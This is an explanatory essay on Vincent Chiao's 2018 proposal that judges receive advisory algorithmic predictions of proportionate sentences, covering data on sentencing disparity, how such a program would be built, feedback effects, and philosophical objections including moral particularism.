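# Vincent Chiao's "Predicting Proportionality: The Case for Algorithmic Sentencing" (2018)

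## The article and the problem it takes up

In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao proposed using a computer program to predict what sentence a judge in the jurisdiction would consider proportionate in a given case. The sentencing judge would receive the prediction as advice and could impose a different sentence.

Chiao has a doctorate in philosophy from Northwestern (2006) and a law degree from Harvard (2008), according to his profile at the University of Toronto Faculty of Law. He was an associate professor at Toronto when he wrote the article, and he worked as a prosecutor in Ontario from October 2017 to January 2018. He presented the paper at Toronto's Centre for Ethics on 6 March 2018 and drafts of it at Berkeley, King's College London and Osgoode Hall. *Criminal Justice Ethics* published the final version later that year. Chiao moved to the University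 of Richmond School of Law in 2022 and has since returned to Toronto.

Chiao argued that using the algorithm need not mean sacrificing justice in individual cases, and that it is attractive even if nobody can settle what punishment is for. He also argued that it is compatible with moral particularism. Particularists hold that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts in favor of a judgment in one case may count against it in another.

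### Proportionality and disparity

Proportionality is the principle that a sentence should match the seriousness of the crime and how much the offender is to blame for it. Canada's Criminal Code has a section on it, and Chiao points out in a note to *Predicting Proportionality* that Israel's legislature made it "the guiding principle in sentencing".

The principle of proportionality has two requirements. Relative proportionality, which many writers call ordinal, requires only that equally serious crimes get equally severe sentences and more serious crimes get more severe ones. Absolute proportionality requires that each crime get the sentence it deserves in itself, whatever sentences other crimes get. A legal system can meet the first requirement and fail the second badly. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg (2023) gives the example of 25 years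 in prison for minor theft, which meets the relative requirement as long as every worse crime brings a longer term. A $100 fine for murder also meets it if lesser crimes bring smaller fines. One way theorists have tried to set the absolute level is to rank all crimes by seriousness and all punishments by severity, then match the two scales at their ends, so that the worst crime gets the harshest punishment and the least serious crime gets the mildest.

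Sentencing disparity means different sentences for relevantly similar cases, here mainly because different judges decide them. Suppose two people with the same record commit the same kind of burglary in the same town. One judge gives the first six months, and another gives the second two years. Nothing about the crimes or the offenders accounts for the extra eighteen months. We don't need to know what sentence burglary deserves to see that these two sentences violate relative proportionality. Chiao wrote that disparity raises "obvious questions about fairness". Ryberg traces the usual form of this complaint to retributivism, the view that punishment is justified because, and to the extent that, the offender deserves it. On this view, if two offenders deserve the same punishment, the state wrongs at least one of them by treating them differently.

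In *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, the economist and lawyer Crystal Yang (2013) recounts the American history of this complaint. In 1973 a federal judge, Marvin Frankel, called judges' nearly unchecked sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable". In 1974 a study for the federal courts in New York and neighbouring states reported that a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines. These bound federal judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*, so judges must consider them but may set them aside.

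### How far judges differ

Sentencing disparity between judges is hard to measure because judges hear different cases. A judge with long average sentences may have heard worse crimes. Random assignment avoids this problem because, over a large number of cases, each judge in a courthouse receives roughly the same mix of offences and criminal records. If two judges' average sentences still differ, the most likely explanation is that they sentence similar cases differently. Medical researchers use the same logic when they randomly assign patients to a vaccine or a placebo.

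The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) applies this method to 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities, from 2005 to 2017. For each case, the Commission calculated the percentage by which the sentence was above or below the guideline minimum, the lowest sentence in the guideline range. A sentence of 39 months where the minimum was 63 counts as −38.1 percent. The Commission then averaged these percentages for each judge and compared judges within the same city. It found that the gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judge averaged 18.2 percentage points in the first period after *Booker*, then grew to 23.7 and, from late 2011, to 27.6. With a guideline minimum of 60 months, a gap of 27.6 points is about sixteen and a half months in prison.

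A gap between two extremes depends heavily on one or two unusual judges, but the standard deviation, which reflects all the judges in a city, also rose, from 5.8 to 8.3 points. Cities differed widely from the average. In the last period the gap was 63.8 points in Philadelphia and 6.9 in Oklahoma City, where it had fallen from 32.1 under the same advisory guidelines. Judges can evidently agree closely when guidelines are only advisory, which is encouraging for Chiao's proposal, though the figures do not show why the Oklahoma City judges came to agree more closely.

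Yang had earlier matched more than 600,000 federal defendants, sentenced between 2000 and 2009, to their judges. Before *Booker*, defendants assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (roughly, harsher than five colleagues in six) received an extra 2.6 months. After two more Supreme Court decisions loosened the guidelines again in 2007, they received an extra 5.3 months. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, found similar differences in more recent data. Its report *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021) covers 159 federal courthouses. In half of them, the typical sentences of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by at least 16 months. The difference was more than 60 months in five courthouses, and there was none in seven.

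These numbers need careful reading because courts do not always assign cases at random. TRAC points out that semi-retired judges, for instance, may play more specialised roles. The problem can be worse outside the criminal courts. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), a reanalysis of American asylum decisions, raises the objection that some immigration judges may get more cases of a certain type, such as those involving minors, and that judges who served in different years could not have been assigned the same cases. This problem affects the Commission's results less, because it compared each sentence with the guideline minimum for that case and not just with other sentences. But it also left out about half of all cases, many because a mandatory minimum penalty or a prosecutor's motion had left the judge little choice, so its figures describe the cases in which judges had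 real discretion.

Averages can also make judges look more alike than they are. Two judges with the same average may disagree about nearly every case, if one is hard on drug offenders and the other on fraudsters. Henrik Sigstad tested how common this is, using data on over 2,900 cases from courts in Norway, Brazil and the United States where several judges vote on the same case. His summary, *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026), reports that in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, the generally more lenient judge wanted the tougher outcome. Requiring strict judges to take a fixed fraction off every sentence would miss much of this disagreement. Chiao's proposal to make a prediction for each case at least addresses it case by case.

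The cleanest test of whether judges sentence consistently is to give many of them the same case. Earlier researchers had done so with short invented stories, which a busy judge might answer without much thought. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, used a better source, a Polish judicial exam in which 232 candidates each had 390 minutes to read a court file of more than 100 pages, sentence the defendant and justify the sentence. Their careers depended on how well they did. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent actual prison and 5 percent a fine. Among those who chose prison, the terms ranged from a few months to several years. The candidates were at the start of their careers and their decisions sent no real defendant to prison, so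 experienced judges might agree more. But since every candidate sentenced the same case, differences between cases cannot explain any of the spread.

### Predicting judges and predicting defendants

The algorithm Chiao proposes in *Predicting Proportionality* predicts the sentence that judges in the jurisdiction would give. It differs from risk assessment tools, which are what American lawyers usually mean when they discuss algorithms in criminal courts. Those tools are programs or scoring sheets that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, and officials use them in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In a note, Chiao distinguishes his proposal, which "is focused on predicting judicial opinion, not criminal behavior," from the "actuarial" methods that the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt had attacked. Harcourt defined these methods as attempts to predict the criminal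 behaviour of a particular person.

The distinction matters because one of the main moral objections to risk assessment at sentencing is that it punishes people for crimes they have not committed. An offender may spend an extra year in prison because other people with a similar age and record went on to offend. Anyone who thinks punishment should depend on what a person has done will find that year unjustified. The objection does not apply directly to Chiao's algorithm, which estimates how judges would respond to the crime and circumstances before the court and makes no forecast about the offender.

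It may still apply indirectly, because judges can have their own hunches about who is dangerous and add time accordingly. A program that learned from their sentences would pick up that habit, even though the change of target means the program itself no longer forecasts who is dangerous. The same worry arises about racial bias, which Chiao took up separately.

The two kinds of prediction also differ in how one would check them. *Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus 2020) explains that developers of risk tools use arrests or convictions as a stand-in for crimes because nobody can observe all the crimes people commit. Sentences are recorded, so one can compare a predicted sentence directly with the actual one. But a perfect score would show only that the program agrees with the judges, who might agree with each other and all be too harsh, as later critics charged.

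### Other proposals from the same years

Chiao did not present the idea as entirely new, and his notes name three related proposals from 2017 or 2018. The proposals differ in what the computer would do.

The closest proposal in spirit is *Punishing on a Curve*, by the legal scholar Adi Leibovitch (2017), which argued that judges measure each case against the others on their own docket. A judge who sees mostly minor crimes comes to regard an ordinary theft as fairly serious, while one who also tries murders does not. In earlier work Leibovitch had found that judges who happened to receive milder cases at first developed harsher sentencing habits than colleagues who began with serious ones. This is one explanation of disparity that doesn't involve prejudice or ideology, and it suggests the mild remedy of showing judges how other courts have sentenced the same offence. Leibovitch illustrated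 the idea with data from neighbouring districts in Pennsylvania. Like Chiao, Leibovitch meant the information as advice. The main difference is that Leibovitch would give the judge the whole distribution of sentences for an offence, whereas Chiao wanted a prediction for the particular case.

Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus worked on decisions about whether to release prisoners early on parole. In the 2017 working paper that Chiao cites, they called their method "synthetic crowdsourcing". A statistical model learns from the past decisions of many officials, then estimates how the whole group would have decided a case that only a few of them heard. Copus tested the approach on California parole hearings in a Berkeley dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*. In their later article, Laqueur and Copus proposed using these estimates after the decision, to move a case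 up the queue for human review if the model indicates that most decision-makers would have gone the other way. Chiao's prediction would reach the judge before sentencing, when it can still prevent an outlier sentence but can also sway a judge who had good reasons to differ.

The third proposal is much more ambitious. In *Sentencing by Computer*, Mirko Bagaric and Wolf (2018) argued that computers could determine sentences more effectively and fairly than human judges. In their view, sentencing suits computers because the court has already established the facts by then, so nobody has to decide which witness to believe. They would write into the program the aggravating factors, which increase the penalty, and the mitigating factors, which reduce it, with a weight for each.

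Chiao rejected this way of building the program. Suppose its designers decide that a breach of trust adds six months (an invented figure). They would need to be sure that it makes a crime worse by that much in every case the rule covers. Chiao briefly objects that the method assumes a sentence is the sum of aggravating and mitigating features, and philosophers dispute whether moral judgment works like that. Chiao's program would instead look for patterns in sentences that judges have already passed. It might find that a breach of trust goes with much longer terms in one kind of case and makes little difference in another, and the designers would not need to explain why.

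Chiao gives up the chance to improve the law through the program. Bagaric and Wolf regard American sentencing law as "fundamentally broken", and they hope that a move to computers would force lawmakers to rethink what sentences should achieve. Their designers could, for example, decide to give previous convictions less weight than courts now do. An algorithm that learns from judges would give them less weight only after judges had started to do so.

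## How the algorithm would be built and used

In Ryberg's account of Chiao's procedure, someone collects past cases, with the facts of each one and the sentence the judge chose, and trains a program to predict the sentence from the facts. A judge who has to sentence a new offender enters the facts and sees the prediction. The judge then passes sentence, which may or may not match the prediction, and gives reasons. The new sentence is added to the data for later predictions.

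In an invented example, ten judges sit in the same courthouse. If each had to sentence the same burglar, they would give 10, 14, 18, 20, 24, 24, 28, 30, 34 and 38 months in prison. The mean is 24 months, and the harshest sentence is 28 months longer than the most lenient.

### Collecting the cases

A program can only use recorded facts, and ordinary court statistics leave out a lot. When a judge sentences someone for several crimes at once, official databases usually record only one "principal" offence, and an administrator often picks it. A burglary sentenced together with an assault can then look like a burglary alone that received an unusually long sentence.

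Gormley (2022), in *Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data Analysis*, describes two attempts to collect better sentencing data. In Scotland, researchers worked with judges to design categories that matched how judges think about cases, including a way to record a whole course of offending together. In England and Wales, for about five years until 2015, Crown Court judges filled in a form about their sentences. The forms recorded details that court files omit, such as remorse and whether the offender was a carer. They were also better on criminal records, because judges listed only the earlier convictions they thought relevant, whereas court staff enter every one.

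Information this good takes time to produce, and Scott (2013), in *The Skeptic's Guide to Information Sharing at Sentencing*, argued that courts are too busy to produce it routinely. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, suggested that software could extract the facts and the judge's reasoning from transcripts and court documents. Language models have since made this much easier, but they can't recover reasons the judge never gave. Only 27 of a sample of 75 Chinese criminal judgments explained the sentence adequately.

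The choice of training cases also matters, because Chiao wants to predict what judges regard as proportionate, and a sentence is evidence of that only if the judge was free to choose it. A judge who imposes a mandatory minimum may think it far too harsh. Plea bargains cause a similar problem where judges defer to the prosecutor. Chinese law requires judges in plea cases to follow the prosecutor's recommended sentence in principle, and in the cities that piloted the system between 2016 and 2018 they did so more than 90 percent of the time. A program trained on those sentences would mostly predict what prosecutors recommend. Excluding such cases would give a cleaner measure of what judges think, but much less data.

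For simplicity, Chiao discusses only prison terms, though he notes that most criminal sentences are not prison terms. This restriction leaves out much of the disagreement between judges. The candidates in the Polish judicial exam, for instance, disagreed mainly about what kind of punishment to use. A working program would have to predict whether the offender goes to prison and, if so, for how long.

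### Training the program

Chiao says in a note to *Predicting Proportionality* that he is "not proposing any particular algorithm", but most candidates work in roughly the same way. The program predicts the sentences in past cases, compares its predictions with the sentences judges gave, and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. The developers then test it on cases they left out of this training.

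The program's predictions depend on how its builders measure error. If it minimises the average squared error, it will predict the mean sentence in similar cases. If it minimises the average absolute error, it will predict the median, or middle, sentence. For the ten burglary judges, both are 24 months. But if the harshest judge gave 138 months instead of 38, the mean would rise to 34 and the median would stay at 24. Chiao refers only to the "central tendency" of judges' sentences, which could mean either.

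A search tool would be simpler. Chiao mentions Rangefindr, a searchable database from a Canadian firm that predicts a range of sentences from decided cases with similar features. But exact matches become scarce as more facts are compared. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and many of those combinations will have few or no past cases. A trained model can still predict a sentence for them by drawing on cases that match only in part.

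All this assumes that the facts of a case predict the sentence. Chiao thought it would be surprising, and "rather disturbing", if they did not. Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, provide a test using 57,080 sentences from the American federal courts in 2016 and 2017. They trained a model on 80 percent of the usable cases and tested it on the rest. The model used facts that a judge may lawfully consider, such as the offence, the criminal record and any mandatory minimum. On the test cases, its predictions accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in sentence length (an adjusted R² of 0.89).

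The R² of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, partly because the inputs included the guideline range, which is an official calculation of roughly how long the sentence should be. A court without numerical guidelines couldn't supply that figure. The sentences also ranged from no prison time to a cap of 540 months, or 45 years. A model can explain much of that variation by telling minor crimes from very serious ones, and still be little help in choosing between 18 and 30 months for a burglary. If sentences had a standard deviation of 60 months (an invented figure), an R² of 0.89 would leave a typical error of about 20 months.

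No program could predict every sentence correctly, because judges disagree. A prediction of 24 months for the burglary would be wrong for eight of the ten judges, and off by 6.8 months on average. Some of the error in any real model is therefore the disparity that Chiao wants to reduce. The rest comes from facts missing from the data, such as something the judge learned at trial. These two sources of error are hard to tell apart. If a judge gives a longer sentence for a good reason that nobody recorded, the program will treat the extra time as mere disagreement.

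Unlike Chiao, Meyer and colleagues wanted to warn defendants at risk of unusually harsh treatment. They marked a sentence as "especially lengthy" if the model put it in the top tenth for cases with the same relevant facts. Then they trained another model to predict who would get such a sentence from facts that should not matter, such as the defendant's race, the location of the court and the party of the president who appointed the judge. This second model had modest success. Given one defendant with an especially lengthy sentence and one without, it would give the first a higher risk score about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure measures how well irrelevant facts predict harsh sentences, so it is little evidence of how accurate Chiao's program would be.

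### Showing a single figure or a range

Once the program is ready, the judge enters the facts of the new case. Some disparity can return at this point, because two judges who disagree about whether a burglar is truly sorry will enter different facts and see different predictions.

Chiao describes the output as a "particularized snapshot of the central tendency" of how judges have treated similar cases, which suggests a single figure. A single figure is easy to use and gives every judge the same reference point. But "24 months" alone would hide that the ten judges in the courthouse would give sentences ranging from 10 to 38 months. Showing the full range would reveal this, but it would give none of them a reason to reconsider, since all their sentences fall within it. A compromise is to show the middle of the distribution. Six of the ten sentences lie between 18 and 30 months, so the other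 four judges would learn that their sentences fall outside the range most of their colleagues use.

The federal model could supply such ranges because it estimates both the expected sentence and how much sentences vary for each kind of case. Meyer and colleagues found that sentences varied much less when the predicted sentence was short than when it was long, so a range of fixed width would be too wide for minor crimes and too narrow for serious ones. The U.S. Sentencing Commission already has a simpler online tool, which Gormley mentions, that gives average sentences for cases with the same main guideline, offence level and criminal history.

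In a note, Chiao describes a version of equal treatment that is compatible with a sentencing range. Before sentencing, similar offenders would have the same odds of receiving any given sentence in a distribution with fixed ends. On this view, two burglars could fairly get 20 and 28 months, as long as they had faced the same odds.

### Why the prediction would be advisory

Chiao wanted the algorithm's predictions to be advisory, not presumptive. Judges must follow presumptive guidance unless they give a sufficient reason not to. The English sentencing guidelines are presumptive, since courts must follow them unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

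One of his reasons concerns prosecutors. Slobogin (2024) writes that in most American states, prosecutors "in essence fix the sentence range" through the charges they bring. Suppose that burglary carries three to six years and theft carries at most one (invented figures). A prosecutor who charges burglary has decided much of the sentence before the judge hears anything. Chiao argued that advisory predictions would reduce this problem, because the prosecutor's choice of charge would not confine the judge to a sentence range.

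The charge could still affect the judge through the prediction. If the program uses the charged offence as one of its facts, a heavier charge will produce a longer predicted sentence, which the judge will have seen even if they reject it. Prosecutors can influence other recorded facts too. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that under new sentencing guidelines, many more drug cases had a recorded weight just above the threshold for harsher treatment. Recording what the offender did separately from the charge would help, but the offender's conduct is hard to establish without a trial, and 97 percent of federal cases in 2016 ended in a plea bargain.

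Advisory predictions would also be easier for judges to accept. Donohue recounts that federal judges strongly disliked the guidelines while they were mandatory, because they felt the rules had turned them into accountants who had to ignore things they could see in front of them. But judges may ignore predictions that are only advisory. Chiao acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, and quotes the legal scholar Kevin Reitz, who found that some advisory guidelines had become "irrelevancies" while others carried nearly as much weight as presumptive ones.

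Under Chiao's proposal, judges would give reasons for their sentences, so that sentencing does not become "an exercise in rubberstamping". This requirement would work best if it applied to every sentence. If judges had to explain only departures from the algorithm's prediction, following it would be less work, and the prediction could gradually become a presumption.

Chiao also wanted judges to set the prediction aside in highly unusual cases, which he called "broken leg" cases after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. If a man goes to the cinema every week, a formula will predict with high confidence that he will go this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

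Zhao Chunhua ran a stall in a park in China where tourists shot at balloons with toy guns. Following the law as written, a court sentenced her to three and a half years for illegal possession of guns. A program trained on gun cases could easily make the same mistake, because hardly any other defendants in the data would have been running a balloon stall.

A judge who dislikes a prediction can nearly always find something unusual about the case. Distinguishing one case from another is easy, as Donohue points out, and appeal courts give trial judges a lot of latitude on the facts. If judges treat too many cases as exceptions, the old disparity will return. Requiring written reasons gives some protection, since other people can check whether the supposedly unusual fact is really rare and whether the program had already taken it into account.

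### Whether judges would take the advice

Chiao expects sentences to move closer together while the mean stays the same. If each of the ten judges moved halfway from the sentence they prefer to the prediction of 24 months, they would give 17, 19, 21, 22, 24, 24, 26, 27, 29 and 31 months. The mean would still be 24 months, which may or may not be the right sentence, but the range would fall from 28 months to 14. The harshest judge would give a burglar 31 months instead of 38, and the most lenient would give 17 instead of 10.

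Ryberg finds it plausible that judges would respond like this, because one explanation of disparity is that they don't always know what sentences their colleagues give. Scott was much more doubtful. A judge can ignore information about other judges' sentences, or even move in the opposite direction. A lenient judge who learns that colleagues give sentences twice as long for burglary might decide that leniency is needed even more.

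Several countries have tried giving judges this kind of information. Canadian researchers built computer databases of past sentences in the 1980s. Two of them, Anthony Doob and Norman Park, warned in 1987 that no such system would help judges who felt comfortable sentencing without it. Chiao quotes the warning and adds that the Canadian effort eventually failed because judges were indifferent to it.

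Scotland's database lasted longer. Senior judges began the project in 1993 with the University of Strathclyde, partly as an alternative to more intrusive guidelines that ministers were proposing. The database grew to about 15,000 High Court cases. Judges could check a sentence they had in mind against sentences in similar cases, but they didn't have to. The next head of the criminal appeal court did not champion the system, and the threat of guidelines receded. Clerks stopped entering new cases, and judges consulted the database less as it went out of date. Gormley concludes that its voluntary nature made it attractive to judges but was also its main weakness.

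This is discouraging for Chiao's proposal, though it doesn't show that judges will reject good predictions. The Scottish database had no permanent home or core funding, and it was already out of date by the time judges gradually stopped using it. A similar database in New South Wales, which belongs to a permanent judicial body, lasted longer. Chiao's program would also be easier for judges to use, because it would give them an estimate for the case before them without a search. Scott thought shared information could still be useful alongside guidelines, especially if defence lawyers and prosecutors could see it too. For example, a lawyer whose client is facing 38 months has good reason to tell the judge that the usual sentence is 24.

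The federal model may also be more useful to lawyers than to judges. Aaron Horowitz, one of its developers, told the news site Government Technology that the part predicting ordinary sentences might help public defenders see how courts had treated comparable cases. He was less sure that anyone would or should use the part predicting harsh sentences, partly because judges may not like being told they are probably biased.

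Chinese courts have gone well beyond the pilot stage. In 2018 China's Supreme Court introduced a system that finds similar cases, and other programs suggest a sentence or warn judges when a proposed sentence is unusual. Users of a commercial program called Little Judge Bao enter the jurisdiction, the offence and the aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and it suggests a narrow range, such as 27 to 28 months. Its designers combined court data with factors from official sentencing guidelines, so it is partly the kind of program that Bagaric and Wolf wanted.

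Judges in China don't have to follow these suggestions. But a judge who goes below the suggested sentence may have to explain why in detail, and may even be accused of corruption, so the suggestions can be nearly binding. Judges have often complained that the systems refer them to irrelevant cases, and systems in different provinces have reportedly given conflicting results for the same case. One likely reason for these problems is patchy data. Beijing's courts published 83 percent of their criminal decisions from 2020 in the national database, while Tibet's published 40 percent.

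### Feeding the sentences back

Adding each new sentence to the data keeps the program current, but it also means that the program starts learning from judges it has already influenced. In the burglary example, the original sentences ran from 10 to 38 months and the new ones run from 17 to 31. If the developers retrain the program on the new sentences, it will still predict 24 months but will show only half as much disagreement, although no judge has changed their mind. A newly appointed judge who favours 38 months would find that nobody gives more than 31, and might conclude that every colleague thinks 38 is too much, even though one of them also favours it.

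The apparent agreement could keep growing. If the judges start from their own private view each time, their sentences will stay between 17 and 31 months. But if they treat their last sentence as their own view and again move halfway toward 24 months, the range will shrink from 14 months to 7, and then to 3.5. The data would then show near-unanimity, even though no judge had heard an argument that 24 months is the right sentence.

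Feedback also slows real changes of opinion. Suppose all ten judges come to think this burglary deserves six months less, so their preferred sentences average 18 months. The program still predicts 24, and the judges, moving halfway toward that prediction, give 21 on average. If the developers retrain it every year on the latest sentences alone, the next two averages are 19.5 and 18.75. If they keep the older cases as well, the change takes longer. Donohue similarly argues that sentencing databases in general are path-dependent, because past judges guide future ones unless the legislature steps in.

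Slow change is sometimes good, since a brief panic about burglary would have less effect on sentences. But unusually harsh sentences can also stay in the data after the reason for them has passed. Chinese authorities sometimes order campaigns against particular crimes, such as one against organised crime in 2018, and judges tend to give harsher sentences while a campaign lasts. Changes in the law cause a similar problem, and Meyer and colleagues warn that amendments to the guidelines could make their model less accurate.

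Developers can deal with some of this by giving older cases less weight and removing those decided under repealed laws. False unanimity needs a different remedy. Judges could write down a provisional sentence before seeing the prediction, much as Scottish judges were supposed to have a sentence in mind before checking the database. Developers could then train the program on the provisional sentences, which in the burglary example would still run from 10 to 38 months. This would work less well over time, because judges who had seen predictions for years would start to have them in mind when writing provisional sentences.

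## The objections the article answers

### Every case is different

Lawyers often say that justice must be individualized. On this view, a judge should sentence the individual defendant, but a program has information only about other people. Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, quotes Chiao's later account of the intuition that showing something "is true of many people just like you" seems very different from showing it is true of you. To illustrate the worry, Bracanović imagines an air force that estimates an applicant's weight from his height and muscle mass without weighing him.

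Bracanović was writing about risk assessment tools, and the example fits those better than it fits Chiao's algorithm. The applicant could step on a scale, but no instrument measures how much prison time a burglar deserves. The court therefore has only a judge's opinion to go on, and the usual opinion of that judge's colleagues is relevant evidence.

Chiao returned to the objection in a 2019 article, where he divided it into three claims: that courts need not treat like cases alike, that no two cases are alike in every relevant way, and that algorithms miss some of the relevant features.

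One objection is that courts need not treat like cases alike. If so, that would undermine the algorithm, but also most of criminal law, which already requires judges to base their decisions on a limited list of facts. A milder version of the objection is more plausible. A burglary may have several equally defensible sentences, say from 18 to 24 months, and then nobody is wronged when one burglar gets 18 and another gets 24. Chiao accepted this, but replied that an algorithm can report a range, and that a case with no single right answer can still have many wrong ones. The reply works, but it narrows the algorithm's purpose. If 18 and 21 months are both fine, there is no reason to move a judge from one toward the other, so the program should only steer judges away from the extremes.

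The objection that no two cases are alike is trivially true if every detail counts. Chiao answered that only a finite number of features are legally relevant. His main example was bail, where the court only has to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release, and two defendants can both be too risky for quite different reasons. The example doesn't apply well to sentencing, where the court has to decide how much punishment to impose and small differences can matter. Chiao conceded that sentencing depends more on comparisons, but said there is still a limit to how much detail is, or should be, legally relevant.

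Chiao's better argument concerns race. Showing that a Black defendant got a longer sentence because of race requires comparing the case with a similar one in which the defendant was white. If no two cases are comparable, nobody can make that comparison, and it is hard even to say what racial bias in sentencing would be.

This defeats the claim that cases cannot be compared, but a more careful critic could answer that comparing them in bulk is different. Across a thousand Black burglars and a thousand white burglars with similar records, the peculiarities of individual cases should roughly cancel out. If the Black burglars get longer sentences, we can detect the bias without knowing the right sentence for any one burglar. The critic can therefore consistently think that racial bias is measurable and that past cases are a poor guide to the one before the court.

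The last objection is that algorithms miss relevant features. A mandatory minimum is a very crude algorithm, since it depends only on the offence. Chiao wrote that concluding from this that every algorithm must be crude is like seeing a sixteen-pixel picture and concluding that no digital image could ever show the Mona Lisa. A modern model can use hundreds or thousands of inputs, but it will still miss anything that courts fail to record, such as remorse. Chiao treated this as an empirical question to settle separately for each program, and he insisted on comparing programs with actual judges, who are often rushed and short of information. He expected most of the benefit to come in routine cases. That seems right, since routine cases also have the most data.

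Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that the right to be "treated as an individual" is a right to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On that reading, individualized justice gives some support to Chiao, since a burglar who gets 38 months because of which judge was sitting that day has also received an unfair share of the burdens.

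### Moral particularism

On a stronger version of this objection, no feature of a crime has a fixed moral weight. Jonathan Dancy, whose book *Ethics Without Principles* Chiao cites, is the best-known defender of this view. It rests on holism about reasons, the idea that a feature can count differently in different cases. For example, the pleasure an action gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

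Crimes can work the same way, as in *R v Latimer*, a 2001 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada that Chiao cites. Robert Latimer, a Saskatchewan farmer, killed his twelve-year-old daughter Tracy, who had severe cerebral palsy and was often in great pain. He said he did it to end her suffering. A killing is normally worse when the killer is the victim's father, because a child depends on a parent for protection. But many people thought that being Tracy's father made Latimer less blameworthy, since he had cared for her for years and seemed to have acted out of love. Others, including disability advocates, thought that killing a disabled child who relied on him was a grave betrayal.

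If holism is true, Chiao was right to reject fixed weights for aggravating factors. Suppose judges give 180 months to a stranger who kills a child out of cruelty and 216 to a parent who does the same. For a killing meant to end suffering, they give 60 months to a family friend and 36 to a parent. Being a parent then adds 36 months when the motive is cruelty and subtracts 24 when it is to end suffering. With equal numbers of each kind of case, the best single weight for being a parent is an extra six months, and a program that adds up fixed weights will miss all four sentences by 15 months each. A program that sorts the cases by motive before considering who the killer was will get all four right.

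Chiao's algorithm can do this because it needs only correlations between facts and sentences, even if no principle lies behind them.

Particularists do accept one constraint that helps Chiao, supervenience. He quotes the philosopher Margaret Olivia Little's statement of it, that two situations "cannot differ in some moral respect without differing in some nonmoral respect". If one killer deserves more punishment than another, the facts of their cases must differ. So even a particularist has grounds to object when two judges give different sentences on exactly the same facts. Chiao adds that the facts can include a family relationship without favouring anyone in particular, because any other parent who did the same thing in the same circumstances would get the same sentence.

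Chiao says in another note that supervenience doesn't guarantee that a program can learn anything. If every case differed from every other in some fact that mattered, past cases wouldn't help predict new ones. Whether useful patterns exist is an empirical question, and the accuracy of the federal model that Meyer and colleagues built suggests that they do.

So particularism is compatible with the algorithm, at least for common types of case, but rare combinations of facts are harder. A program can learn that a parent's motive reverses the usual pattern only if its data include enough parents who killed to end suffering, and a whole country may have only a handful of them in a decade. Developers usually stop programs from generalizing from two or three cases, because the resulting patterns tend to be flukes. The program would then group a case like Latimer's with more common killings by parents,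 many of them cruel, and predict too long a sentence. Ryberg reports a similar worry from Uri Schild, who studied early sentencing software and feared that, with little data, it would group violent professional bank robbers with other offenders.

In the few relevant cases, a mandatory minimum may also hide what sentence the judge thought was right. Latimer got life with no parole for ten years, the minimum for second-degree murder, although the trial judge had tried to give him a year in prison and a year on probation.

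The prediction is only advisory, so a judge can ignore it in a case like this. But the judge has to realise that the case is rare, and a prediction of 180 months looks the same whether it is based on four hundred cases or four. Showing the number of close matches beside the prediction would be an easy improvement.

### Disagreement about what punishment is for

Canada's Criminal Code gives judges several purposes for sentencing, including deterrence, rehabilitation and the denunciation of crime, and Chiao notes that the Supreme Court of Canada added retribution. These purposes often conflict. A young burglar with a drug habit might get 36 months from a judge who wants to deter others, but a few months with treatment from one who wants him to stop offending. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a prediction of the typical sentence represents when judges pursue different purposes.

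Chiao answers that people who disagree about the purposes of punishment still share a commitment to proportionality. The Canadian code requires every sentence to be proportionate, whichever purposes the judge has in mind, and the Israeli statute makes the principle similarly central. In 2019 he added that virtually all the major theories of punishment endorse proportionality, so a program that predicts proportionate sentences should appeal to people who otherwise disagree.

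Limiting retributivism, a theory developed by the criminologist Norval Morris and cited by Chiao, gives proportionality this role. It holds that desert sets only the outer limits of a sentence. Within those limits, the judge may consider deterrence, rehabilitation or cost. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for legislation, takes this approach when it calls for sentences "within a range of severity proportionate to the gravity of offenses". Israeli judges likewise start by setting a proportionate range for the crime.

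Some versions of the theory set only an upper limit. In *Proportionalities*, Lee (2024) restates one such proposal, by the legal scholar McLeod, as a call for judges to use proportionality to cap sentences.

Limiting retributivism lets people with different aims work within one system, but it is hard to reconcile with a program that predicts the typical sentence. If desert allows anything from 12 to 36 months for a burglary, sentences of 14 and 34 months are both proportionate, and any criticism of the gap between them must rest on other grounds. A judge would need the program to supply the upper limit, but court records show only the sentence a judge chose, not the longest one the judge would have accepted.

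There is also good reason to doubt that judges and theorists mean the same thing by proportionality. In *Proportionality, Constraint, and Culpability* (2021), Berman calls the consensus on proportionality "only superficial". Theorists disagree about what makes a crime serious, whether a sentence can be disproportionately lenient, and whether proportionality can be absolute or only relative. In *The Principle of Proportionality in Sentencing* (2022), Manikis argues that the term now covers so many different ideas that it risks becoming useless to the people who pass sentence.

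The disagreement would affect the predictions. Suppose five judges would give a burglar 12 months because they think that is all he deserves, and five others would give him 36 because they count his long record as part of the seriousness of the crime. All ten call their sentence proportionate. The mean is 24 months, which all ten would reject.

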